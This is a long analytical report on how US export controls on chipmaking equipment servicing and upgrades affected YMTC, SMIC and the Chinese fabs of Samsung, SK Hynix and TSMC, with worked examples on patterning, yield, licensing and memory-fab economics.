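Within days of the October 2022 rules, Lam Research and KLA had paused support for machines already installed at YMTC, stopped installing new ones and begun withdrawing their staff, according to the Wall Street Journal. They acted before BIS had explained its terms, which was the safer choice for suppliers facing possible penalties. BIS published its first answers to common questions on October 28, covering the meaning of a "facility" and the limits on US persons, according to National Law Review.

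The United States also lost some information when the engineers left. When a commenter warned that Chinese fabs might resell machines to military manufacturers, BIS pointed out that equipment makers usually have staff on site, but many of those at YMTC had left because of the service restrictions.

YMTC also lost some of its own staff. The Financial Times reported in October 2022 that the company had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave. The request is consistent with the US-person control, which covered Americans working on foreign machines for Chinese employers.

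The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, citing the risk that it would pass American goods to Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese companies already on the list. Suppliers to YMTC's advanced fab already needed licenses, so the listing changed less than Jinhua's had. It mainly extended the license requirement to American goods sent anywhere in the company, including offices, laboratories and any future fab making older chips, so suppliers no longer had to work out what a particular building produced.

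In December 2022, TrendForce predicted that YMTC might leave the market for 3D NAND by 2024, and in January 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that it would lay off up to 10% of its staff. But the global memory industry was in a severe slump, and even larger producers that could still get their machines serviced were cutting output. Nikkei had also reported in October 2022 that Apple had shelved a plan to use YMTC's chips in iPhones. The layoffs are therefore poor evidence of how the loss of service affected production. The halt to installation is better evidence, because it directly prevented YMTC from bringing new American machines into use.

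### Newer chips and a larger market share

In November 2022, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a retail drive. The chip put YMTC among the leaders in layer count. But chips take months to make, package and sell, so YMTC had almost certainly produced this one before the American engineers left, and it doesn't show how the company coped without them.

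A more informative teardown came in early 2025, when TechInsights found a YMTC chip with 294 gate layers, some of which store no data. YMTC must have been making it by 2024, at least a year after the withdrawal. The two discoveries were a little over two years apart. Micron, with full access to American suppliers, took two years to go from its 232-layer chip to its 276-layer one. Retail dates are only a rough guide to when production began, but they make a technical delay of several years unlikely.

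Layer counts do not measure how many chips fail or what each one costs. Even if YMTC threw away far more wafers than its competitors, its finished chips could look just as advanced. Market share is a partial check, since a company with very low yields would struggle to supply large volumes.

YMTC's share of the NAND market rose from 8% to 13% in a year, according to TechNode's *YMTC NAND market share climbs to 13% as global competition intensifies* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it shipped 14% of the world's NAND measured by storage capacity and passed the Japanese maker Kioxia to become the third-largest supplier. Samsung had 25% and SK Hynix 22%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in China Economic Review's *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026), which is also the source for YMTC's second-quarter share and rank. YMTC's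 shipments were 22% higher than a year earlier, partly because it made more of its latest generation of chips.

Revenue figures look even better for YMTC but are less useful here. Yang (2026), in *Charts*, cites a Counterpoint projection that YMTC's revenue would grow six times as fast as the industry's in 2026. Kwon (2026), in *中 YMTC 낸드 성장세 거세...日 키옥시아 따라잡고 삼성·하닉 추격*, reports that industry revenue rose 70% in the second quarter alone while the average price rose 55%, which implies that the industry shipped only about 10% more storage than in the previous quarter. YMTC's own shipments rose 5%. Much of its extra income that spring came from a shortage, which let it charge more for its chips without better-maintained machines.

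Even the growth in shipments does not show how many wafers YMTC processed. A maker that goes from 200 layers to 250 gets about 25% more storage from each wafer if nothing else changes, although the deeper stack needs more deposition and etching time. The 22% increase in YMTC's shipments could have come mainly from newer chips, mainly from more machines, or from both. Li (2026), in *China memory catch-up broadens*, reports that YMTC's output used a more advanced mix of layer counts than SK Hynix's, which suggests that newer chips played a large part.

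Chinese machines explain some of the recovery. The South China Morning Post reported in April 2023 that YMTC was working on advanced NAND with domestic equipment and had placed large orders with Naura, which had also supplied Jinhua. In 2025 Tom's Hardware cited an estimate that 45% of YMTC's equipment was Chinese, and reported that the company planned a trial line using only Chinese machines. YMTC reportedly also aimed for 15% of the NAND market by the end of 2026, and had nearly reached that share by mid-2026. Teardowns cannot confirm the 45% estimate, because a finished memory cell does not show who made the machine that etched it.

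### Delay, or progress without American service

The argument that the rules delayed YMTC by years rests mainly on its expansion. American suppliers stopped installing machines in October 2022, and the company had to find Chinese or other non-American replacements, qualify them and adjust its process to suit them. Its share was still 8% in 2025 and then rose quickly. This pattern is consistent with a large expansion that came two or three years late, but also with YMTC waiting for the slump to end and then expanding during a boom.

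The evidence on technology better supports the opposite argument, that YMTC advanced without American service. Its progress to 294 gate layers took about as long as a comparable step at Micron, and TrendForce's warning that YMTC might leave the market proved wrong. But YMTC did not lose all foreign service, because American law still let Dutch and Japanese companies send their own engineers with their own parts. From late 2023, those engineers could be Americans. YMTC may also have bought American parts through intermediaries, hired people who had worked for the toolmakers, or taken parts from idle machines. Its success therefore shows that a mature fab can survive losing authorized American support, but not how it would fare if every foreign toolmaker left.

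The rules most likely delayed YMTC's expansion more than its technology. This only partly matches what Jinhua's case would suggest, since dependence on outside engineers there seemed likely to slow both new technology and new capacity. Unlike Jinhua, YMTC had its own experienced process team in 2022. Losing access to new American machines probably harmed YMTC more than losing service on its old ones, but public evidence cannot separate the two effects because both losses happened in the same week.

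Maintenance records from YMTC's first fab would come closest to separating the effects of losing service from those of the ban on new equipment. The fab had American, Japanese and Dutch machines of similar age, and only the American ones lost their makers' support in 2022. If losing service mattered a great deal, the American machines should have spent more and more time waiting for parts from 2023 onward, while the others ran normally. If the ban on new equipment caused most of the harm, the old American machines should have stayed about as productive as the rest, and new lines should have started late. Monthly wafer counts for each building and yields for each generation of chip would also help. Samsung's NAND plant in Xi'an, which American rules allowed to keep receiving maintenance, would provide a second comparison.

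## SMIC: advanced chips on serviced foreign machines

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, has produced three generations of 7 nm-class chips without an EUV scanner. Its main customer for them is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List that December and barred American service at its advanced fabs in 2022, but SMIC kept improving. However, SMIC has never faced a full service ban, because ASML and the Japanese toolmakers could still maintain their own machines in China, so its progress is limited evidence against service restrictions.

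### Three generations of 7 nm

SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019. It has published little about its more advanced processes, so the dates for those come from analysts who buy finished products and cut the chips open.

SMIC's first 7 nm process, N+1, became public in mid-2022, in a chip for mining bitcoin. Mining chips are small and repetitive, so this was weak evidence that SMIC could make a complex processor. Stronger evidence came in August 2023, when Huawei began selling a phone whose processor SMIC had made on its next process, N+2. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* concluded that the American rules of October 2022 were too loose to stop China from getting around them. TSMC had shipped its own 7 nm chips in 2018, and SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* put SMIC about five years behind.

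N+3 followed in late 2025, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process and found it well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) reported that the tightest wiring pitch had shrunk from about 40 nm on N+2 to 32.5 nm. Transistor density was 113.4 million per square millimeter, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV scanners.

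TSMC brought N6 into volume production around the end of 2020, so SMIC was still about five years behind. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC would need another generation, N+4, to match the density of TSMC's 5 nm chips, so the 5 nm label that press reports often give SMIC's newest process is generous. The Kirin 9030 Pro also performs like an Android flagship from three years earlier, partly because of Huawei's own core designs.

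Huawei's next step relied less on lithography. Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, reported that in September 2026 the company launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks layers of logic inside one chip. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, described a teardown that examined how the stacking works. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint without printing finer lines, so a freeze on scanner performance would not prevent it.

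### What multiple patterning asks of a scanner

SMIC reaches these dimensions with multiple patterning. A simplified example shows what the extra printing and etching steps cost.

A chip might have 40 layers that need an immersion scanner. With one exposure per layer, each wafer would go through a scanner 40 times. But if 12 of the layers are too fine for a single exposure, six might need two exposures each and six might need four, counting the exposures that cut finished lines to length. The total would then be 28 + 12 + 24 = 64 exposures, or 1.6 times as many. This ratio is realistic, since Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

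ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a throughput of 330 wafers an hour. At that rate, a scanner running nonstop for 30 days would complete 237,600 exposures. Each exposure can spoil chips. Suppose each one leaves 99.5% of the chips usable when the scanner is well calibrated, and 99% when it is not.

| | Every layer printed once | 12 layers split |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per wafer | 40 | 64 |
| Wafers per scanner per month | 5,940 | 3,712 |
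| Usable chips, good calibration | 82% | 73% |
| Usable chips, poor calibration | 67% | 53% |

With good calibration, splitting the layers reduces the number of usable chips from each scanner by 45%, because fewer wafers get through and fewer chips on each wafer work. Poor calibration then reduces the split process's usable chips by another 28%, compared with 18% for the simple process. The error rates are invented, but the split process would generally lose more because a small fault does more damage when the fab repeats it 64 times.

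Alignment also matters more when a fab prints a pattern in separate exposures. Suppose a fab wants wires 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps between them. If it prints them all in one exposure that lands 2.5 nm off target, the whole pattern shifts and the gaps stay the same. If it prints every second wire in a separate exposure, the same error in that exposure narrows one gap to 17.5 nm and widens the next to 22.5 nm.

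Self-aligned methods avoid this problem because the thin walls left by the deposition step set the spacing. The fab still has to cut the lines into separate wires, and the edge of each cut has to fall in the gap between two neighbors. On N+3, Ahmad and Wagner measured the finest wires at 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which at a pitch of 32.5 nm leaves gaps of about 10 nm. A cut edge aimed at the middle of a gap can therefore be off by about 5 nm before it reaches a wire. ASML rates the NXT:1980Fi's overlay at 2.5 nm when different machines print the two layers, so overlay error can use up half of that margin, and the fab must also allow for errors in the size of the cut.

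A slightly worn wafer stage that causes no trouble at 28 nm can ruin chips at 7 nm. A fab making chips as advanced as SMIC's therefore needs more frequent calibration and gains more from any upgrade that improves overlay.

### Output and yield in 2026

Estimates of advanced chip production differ by a factor of two or more. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, put China's total output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had earlier forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Part of the difference may be that Nikkei's sources described output while SemiAnalysis counted capacity, which can include lines not yet running well.

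SMIC's capacity use and revenue do not settle the matter because both figures cover the whole company, which mostly makes older kinds of chip. The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its revenue then rose to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

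Huawei's sales of AI chips are a poor guide as well. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. But TSMC had made many of the 2025 dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), which Huawei bought through a shell company. The 2026 estimate includes about 1.07 million chips of the newer Ascend 950 series, each with two dies of roughly 400 square millimeters. A wafer has room for about 140 such dies. Even if only one in five worked, SMIC would need just over 6,000 wafers a month, about a third of the lower estimate of Chinese output.

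Epoch AI says Ascend production is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say SMIC's limited capacity is holding back China's AI chips in general. Both can be right, because Huawei's phone processors use the same SMIC processes and leave less capacity for other companies.

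Yield estimates for the "5 nm" process, probably N+3, vary even more. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a figure as low as 20%, with costs 40–50% above TSMC's. A Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki in 2025 gave an expected yield of about 30%. An online tipster claimed 60–70%, but Wccftech advised readers not to believe it.

Most of these figures leave out the size of the chip, but a production line that yields 70% on a small chip could yield 20% on a larger one. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of small phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect rate. By the same formula, about 35% of Ascend 950 dies would work.

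### Who looked after the machines

SMIC's Entity List designation in December 2020 was much milder than Jinhua's. BIS would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would consider everything else case by case. The word "uniquely" kept many items useful for advanced chips outside that presumption, because an etching machine or a spare pump that works at 7 nm usually works at 28 nm too.

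In October 2021 Reuters reported, from documents released by a congressional committee, that the Commerce Department had approved 188 licenses for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. The licenses were worth nearly $42 billion, and more than nine in ten applications had succeeded. The total is the maximum that suppliers could ship, not the amount they shipped, and it does not separate spare parts or service from new machines. Even so, SMIC had a legal way to obtain American equipment and support while it was developing its first 7 nm processes.

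The October 2022 rules ended most American servicing at SMIC's advanced fabs, as they did at YMTC's. SMIC could still get American service at its older fabs, subject to its Entity List terms.

N+2 is weak evidence of how well SMIC coped with this loss. Huawei's phone went on sale less than a year after the rules took effect, so SMIC had probably developed most of the process on machines that American engineers had installed and tuned. N+3 is much better evidence because it appeared three years after the rules took effect.

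TrendForce's *ASML Might Not Be Able to Provide Advanced Chipmaking Maintenance Services* (2024) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed in July 2024 that the company still had staff in Chinese customers' fabs. ASML usually sells its machines with maintenance agreements. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants this servicing to end, reported in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that ASML was still servicing machines in China in December 2025. Dutch licensing limited what ASML could do. Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report, says that ASML could keep existing machines running but could not improve their overlay or raise their throughput by more than 1%, which is less than three wafers an hour on a scanner that processes 275.

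Fedasiuk and Torres, who also favor a ban, say that these machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, often done on site by ASML. If so, a typical scanner at SMIC would have needed this maintenance about four times between the first N+2 phone and the first N+3 phone.

Japanese suppliers also continued their work, though it has drawn less attention. McGuire (2025) told Congress that Dutch and Japanese rules did not fully match the American ones, so advanced Chinese fabs kept access to allied tools, components and servicing. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP based on toolmakers' sales data, found that non-American suppliers' sales to restricted Chinese companies had fallen only slightly in early 2025. An executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* said that most Chinese production lines still used lithography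 machines from ASML or Nikon.

None of these sources names the SMIC buildings that ASML or Japanese engineers visited, or lists the work they did there. SMIC's advanced lines very likely received some foreign service, since the rules allowed it and the suppliers had contracts to fulfill, but the extent of that service is unknown.

The one public sign of maintenance trouble at SMIC came in May 2025, when the company told investors that a problem during annual maintenance at one of its plants had hurt yields, and that some new equipment needed improvement. A poster on SemiWiki counted maintenance among the obstacles to SMIC's 5 nm plans. But SMIC did not link the yield problem to its advanced lines or to a lack of foreign help, and fabs with full supplier support have such accidents too.

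### Upgrades from the secondary market

On December 19, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had improved older ASML scanners without ASML's help. The machines included the NXT:1980i, on which many fabs make 7 nm chips. According to Fudzilla's summary, the fabs bought better wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the secondary market abroad, shipped them to China and had third-party engineers install them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* also lists control subsystems, and reports that some parts came from dismantled machines outside China and that the engineers included former lithography specialists.

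The choice of parts makes technical sense because the stage and sensors largely determine where each exposure lands, which directly affects overlay. In the worked example, raising the share of chips that survive each exposure from 99% to 99.5% would give the fab 38% more usable chips per wafer.

The newspaper's sources said the changes had helped raise the output of AI chips, but the size of the gain is unknown. The published accounts give no before-and-after figures for overlay, yield or wafer output, nor the number of scanners the engineers modified. SMIC and Huawei both run 7 nm lines on older ASML machines, but it was unclear whether both had obtained the full set of components.

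The sourcing is moderately good. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people familiar with the work, and the later articles mostly repeat its account, so they are not independent confirmation. ASML did not confirm or deny that the upgrades had taken place, but said that it complied with the law and did not support upgrades beyond what the law permitted.

Another report gives some reason to doubt how much outside engineers can do. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that a Chinese team damaged an ASML scanner while trying to reverse-engineer it, and then had to ask ASML for technical support. That story is thinly sourced too, and reverse-engineering a scanner is a different job from fitting a better stage. If both stories are true, Chinese engineers can replace some major components but still need ASML for faults they do not understand.

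The upgrades cannot explain all of SMIC's progress. Fudzilla says that China's newest lines use the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, newer ASML scanners that reached the country before the Dutch government revoked the export licenses. A teardown shows how fine a chip's wires are, but not whether SMIC printed them on an upgraded old scanner or on a newer one with better overlay from the start.

### What SMIC's progress says about service bans

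SMIC's case is most informative about the loss of American service. Quadruple patterning depends heavily on deposition and etching machines. SMIC lost authorized support for the American ones at its advanced fabs in 2022 but still brought N+3 into production by 2025. If the American rules were meant to keep SMIC from advancing beyond its existing technology, they failed. Japanese and Chinese suppliers probably filled much of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese companies' share of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment had passed 40% by 2025.

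Chinese-made immersion scanners were still in testing in 2026, so SMIC had no comparable substitute for its installed machines, but it did not need one while ASML could maintain them. SMIC's progress therefore cannot show that a full service ban would fail. The unofficial upgrades do not show this either, because replacing a stage while the maker still maintains the rest of the machine is easier than keeping every part working for years without the maker.

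The case shows that a government cannot keep a fab at one process node just by refusing to sell it better machines. SMIC moved from N+1 to N+3 by adding patterning steps and changing the layout of its transistors, and ordinary maintenance was enough to support some of that work. Even a perfectly enforced ban on upgrades would not have ruled out these changes, because the fab's own engineers made them.

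The controls look more successful if the aim is to slow SMIC. It has stayed about five years behind TSMC on comparable processes. Its costs are higher, and its advanced output is a small fraction of TSMC's. Most of that handicap probably comes from SMIC's lack of EUV scanners rather than from limits on servicing.

Restrictions that apply only to SMIC are also becoming less useful. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, at the government's direction. Hua Hong was expected to make several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. A service rule that named only SMIC's fabs would not cover Hua Hong's lines.

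N+4 would depend more on the condition of the scanners than N+3 does. Ahmad and Wagner expect that SMIC would have to shrink a second wiring layer from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning there too, with more exposures and less room for overlay error. If SMIC lost foreign scanner service before N+4 was working, N+4 would probably suffer sooner than the chips SMIC already makes.

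## Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China: maintenance without upgrades

Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and TSMC also own advanced fabs in China, which use many of the same American machines as YMTC's and SMIC's fabs. The United States has not tried to shut them. Since August 2025, its stated policy has been to license what these fabs need to keep running and to refuse anything that would expand or upgrade them. But American officials seem to have resisted expansion more firmly than upgrades. By late 2026, both Korean companies were moving their Chinese fabs to newer generations of memory.

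### What the fabs make

The Korean companies depend on their Chinese fabs far more than TSMC does.

| Fab | Owner | Main products in 2026 | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND, about 200 layers, moving to 286 | 30–40% of its NAND |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND, 192 layers, moving to 240 or more | 40–45% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM, up to the 1a generation | About 40% of its DRAM |
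| Nanjing | TSMC | Processors and other logic chips, 16 and 28 nm | About 3% of its capacity |

The higher figure for Xi'an comes from a Reuters report summarized by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*. The lower figure and the one for SK Hynix's NAND are TrendForce estimates that appear in 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026). Wuxi's share is a common press estimate, and Taiwan's economics ministry gave the share for Nanjing in 2025. SK Hynix acquired the Dalian fab when it bought Intel's NAND business, and its American subsidiary Solidigm has no other NAND fab. DRAM makers name their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z and 1a, each finer than the one before.

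### From exemptions to annual licenses

The October 2022 rules covered any advanced fab in China, whoever owned it. The Commerce Department gave the Korean companies exemptions, according to Reuters' *US Puts Up Barriers to Korean Chipmakers Manufacturing in China* (2025). The exemptions were at first one-year authorizations, and TSMC received one too.

In 2023 BIS gave the Korean fabs a more durable permission by making them validated end users, and TSMC's Nanjing fab later gained the same status. A validated end user is a named facility that can receive approved types of American goods, software and technology under one general authorization, so its suppliers do not have to apply for licenses. Lam Research, for example, could send an etching machine or a spare pump to Xi'an without one. A committee that includes the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce approves each facility.

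On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would end the Korean-owned fabs' validated end-user (VEU) status on December 31. TSMC's Nanjing fab also lost its status, according to *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS called the program a loophole because no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege.

BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that revoking the authorizations would add 1,000 license applications a year. That is far more than BIS had expected from its 2022 controls, which gives some idea of how many shipments the Korean fabs had been receiving without a license. BIS put the extra paperwork at 495 hours a year, or about half an hour per application, not counting the time a fab spends waiting for an answer.

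In late December 2025, the United States granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses to bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese fabs during 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters story, *U.S. approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC said at the start of January that it had received an annual license for Nanjing. Neither the companies nor BIS published the terms, so it is unclear how much equipment the licenses covered or what conditions applied.

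As of December 9, 2026, the United States had not issued the Korean companies' licenses for 2027, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026). It may still issue them, since it approved the 2026 licenses only days before they were needed. The companies would need these licenses even if Congress passed the MATCH Act, which would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs from its new restrictions.

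### What counts as an upgrade

In a 2025 press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, BIS said it would grant the companies licenses to operate their existing fabs in China, but that it "does not intend to grant licenses to expand capacity or upgrade technology". The regulation published a few days later only removes three names from a list. It does not contain this licensing policy, so officials can depart from it without changing the regulation. Neither document defines an upgrade.

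An "upgrade" would be hard to define for a memory fab. Memory makers normally bring out a new generation of chips every year or two, and they make it largely on machines they already own. To convert a NAND line from 192 to 240 layers, engineers deposit more pairs of films, etch deeper holes and change the settings for many other steps. Some etching machines need new chambers or stronger power supplies to cut the deeper holes, but many other machines stay as they are.

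An official reviewing a license application can compare the requested part with the one it replaces, but even an ordinary pump may be going into a line that the fab is about to convert. The official can also check the quantity. If a fab normally wears out 20 pumps a year and asks for 100, it is probably expanding as well as replacing worn pumps.

Officials can also limit how advanced the chips themselves may be. The United States seems to have done this at Dalian, where SK Hynix had permission to make NAND with up to 240 layers, according to people Reuters interviewed. Such a limit is fairly easy to enforce, because anyone can buy a drive and have a laboratory count the layers. But Dalian was making 192-layer chips, so a 240-layer limit allows the plant to upgrade up to that point before it blocks further upgrades.

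Capacity is just as hard to define, because officials could count machines, wafers or the amount of storage on those wafers. Suppose a fab has 40 machines for etching the deep holes, and these machines limit its output. In the example below, etching time and storage per wafer both rise in proportion to the number of layers. All the figures except the layer counts are invented.

| | Etching machines | Wafers per month | Total storage |
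|---|---|---|---|
| 192 layers | 40 | 40,000 | 100 |
| 240 layers, no new machines | 40 | 32,000 | 100 |
| 240 layers, ten more machines | 50 | 40,000 | 125 |

Without new machines, the converted fab makes fewer wafers but the same amount of storage, so it saves on wafers and chemicals. If it buys ten more etching machines, its wafer capacity is still no higher than before the conversion, but it makes 25% more storage, an increase that an official counting only wafers would miss.

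Etching slows as holes get deeper, so a fab may need more machines to keep its wafer output steady. Chipmakers also fit cells closer together, which adds storage without adding layers. Samsung's V9 generation has 21% more layers than V8, but 50% more storage capacity.

### A pump, a faster module and a software release

Suppose one of the Korean fabs asks for three items that fall under American jurisdiction: a pump, a replacement module and a software update.

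A supplier needs a license to replace a fab's failed pump with an identical one, but BIS has said that it intends to grant licenses for equipment a fab needs to keep operating. It is less clear whether BIS would grant the license if the fab had already converted the line to a newer generation. BIS promised to support "existing fabs" and did not mention existing processes, so officials could approve a pump that keeps an upgraded line running.

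The replacement module moves wafers through an etching machine faster, raising the machine's output from 20 to 25 wafers an hour. If the old module still works, the policy suggests refusal, because the new one would serve only to increase production. If the old module has broken and the supplier no longer makes it, refusal would leave the machine idle, even though BIS has promised to let the fab operate. An official could approve the new module on condition that the supplier limits it to 20 wafers an hour, or could accept the gain because a slower step elsewhere limits the fab's output. The policy contains no rule for choosing between these options.

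The software release fixes a fault that sometimes stops a scanner, which is maintenance, but it also reduces overlay error, which is an upgrade. BIS could ask the supplier for a version with only the fix, but that would take extra work and testing, and the supplier might have to maintain it separately for years. Otherwise BIS has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to justify allowing the better overlay. The improvement could matter a good deal at Wuxi, which makes DRAM, because DRAM depends more on fine lithography than NAND does.

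Numerical limits, like those the Dutch government reportedly sets on ASML's servicing in China, would make the module and the software easier to judge. BIS has published no similar limits for the Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs. It could apply the test for improvements in its replacement-parts exception, but it has not said that it does.

### Upgrades that went ahead

The United States was limiting upgrades at these fabs before it announced a policy on them. In 2021 SK Hynix planned to install EUV scanners at Wuxi, but American officials objected, and Reuters reported that the plan was in jeopardy (Taipei Times, 2021). In 2023 TrendForce said, according to the South China Morning Post, that SK Hynix had also dropped a plan to move Wuxi's main process from 1y to the newer 1z and would instead make more chips on its old 21 nm lines. SK Hynix did not respond to requests for comment.

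If TrendForce was right, the setback was temporary. Korean press reports relayed by TrendForce said that Wuxi had moved from 1z to 1a, two generations beyond 1y, by March 2026. They also said that SK Hynix's equipment investment in China had grown tenfold in 2025 and that Wuxi accounted for about 90% of its equipment transactions. The company sent machines from its Korean plants to China and moved older ones back to Korea. Its Chinese fabs were validated end users throughout 2025, so this spending is weak evidence of how strictly the United States has applied the new policy. After the August announcement, the company had good reason to bring in as much equipment as it could before the end of the year.

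Samsung's work at Xi'an is a better test because it continued under the annual license. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Samsung was converting the fab to 286-layer V9 chips under a project called Monami. According to its sources, Samsung aimed to process 5,000 wafers a month that December and 40,000 a year later. A Korean report relayed by 凤凰网 in November said V9 output was already about 10,000 wafers a month and the target was 50,000 within a year. The two accounts differ on initial output, but both describe a large change in technology.

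Samsung said the work complied with American rules and that it was neither expanding capacity nor building a new fab. The planned conversion of 20–30% of its older V6 lines fits this description. But another Korean report said Samsung was also installing a new plating line in an empty clean room at Xi'an, with machines due around February 2027. The claim about capacity could still be true if Samsung measures capacity in wafers and retires enough older production. Any American machines arriving in February would need a license for 2027.

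Reuters could not determine how much of the equipment for the Korean upgrades the United States had approved. When asked, BIS referred only to its 2025 statement, according to 凤凰网's *三星和SK海力士推进中国工厂NAND升级，计划生产286层芯片* (2026). American officials may have approved the upgrades privately despite the published policy, which would fit the reported 240-layer limit at Dalian. The companies may also have relied on machines they brought in before 2026, or on equipment from other countries.

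Chinese equipment could become one such alternative. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Samsung and SK Hynix had been evaluating etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC for about two years, as insurance against tighter American controls. Both companies denied testing AMEC's machines for use in China.

Expansion has met more resistance. SK Hynix wanted to ship more American machines to Dalian and use income from the added production to help pay for a Solidigm fab in New York State. As of December 4, 2026, the United States had not granted the licenses, and Solidigm had dropped its plan to invest about $45 billion in New York, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The state governor's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration. One of Reuters' sources said that a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed to the decision,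 in addition to the delay at Dalian.

### Investment and planning under one-year licenses

Samsung and SK Hynix have kept investing in their Chinese fabs, spending a combined 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) on them in 2025, according to TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026). In August 2026, Wang reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks grow* that both companies were increasing equipment spending on their existing Chinese NAND lines through 2027.

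It is harder to show that American rules have moved investment elsewhere. In 2023 Reuters reported that, according to TrendForce, SK Hynix was shifting its expansion back to South Korea and leaving Wuxi to serve Chinese customers and the market for older DRAM. South Korean companies have since announced plans to invest $518 billion in chip plants at home. But PBS attributes the plans to AI demand, and the companies would probably have built most of the new capacity in Korea anyway.

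One-year licenses make it difficult to plan for spare parts, because nobody knows exactly which parts will fail. A validated end user could order more as it needed them, but a fab whose license sets quantities has to request enough in advance. Suppose a fab has 100 etching machines, and each has a 5% chance of needing a certain valve during the year. The fab expects to use five valves, but it needs nine to be about 97% sure of not running out. It therefore has to request almost twice what it expects to use, which may look like stockpiling to an official. If it plans this way for 1,000 different parts, it should still expect to run short of about 30 of them.

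A company may order a new machine in the summer, receive it the following spring and spend months qualifying it. If its license ends in December, it has to commit money before it knows whether it can import the machine or obtain parts for it the year after.

*South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) reported that the revocation raised fears in South Korea of disrupted production. The South Korean government told American officials that the fabs mattered to the global chip supply, and it continued to negotiate. Taiwan's economics ministry said that the loss of Nanjing's status would not harm the competitiveness of Taiwan's industry. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said that the United States was using export controls for selfish reasons. Samsung and SK Hynix have said little in public. An industry expert quoted by 권 in December 2026 argued that Seoul should negotiate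 for them, because companies find it hard to speak openly about such matters.

### How a working fab becomes uncompetitive

A fab that is maintained but not upgraded can fail commercially while all its machines still work. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so makers compete largely on cost per unit of storage, which falls with each generation.

Suppose one fab stays at 192 layers while a rival moves to 286, and the rival's wafers cost 10% more to make because they need more deposition and etching. If storage per wafer rises in proportion to the number of layers, the rival's cost per unit of storage is 1.10 ÷ (286 ÷ 192), or about 74%, of the 192-layer fab's.

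If a unit of storage costs the frozen fab $80 to make, it costs the rival about $59. At a price of $100, both make money. If the price falls by 30% to $70, the frozen fab loses $10 on each unit, while the rival still earns $11. Bank of America reported a fall of this size for a common type of NAND chip in the third quarter of 2026.

The owner might keep the frozen fab running for a time, because part of the $80 is the cost of machines it has already bought, and $70 may still cover materials, electricity and wages. But the owner would have little reason to invest in the fab, and a further drop in price could close it even if no machine had broken down.

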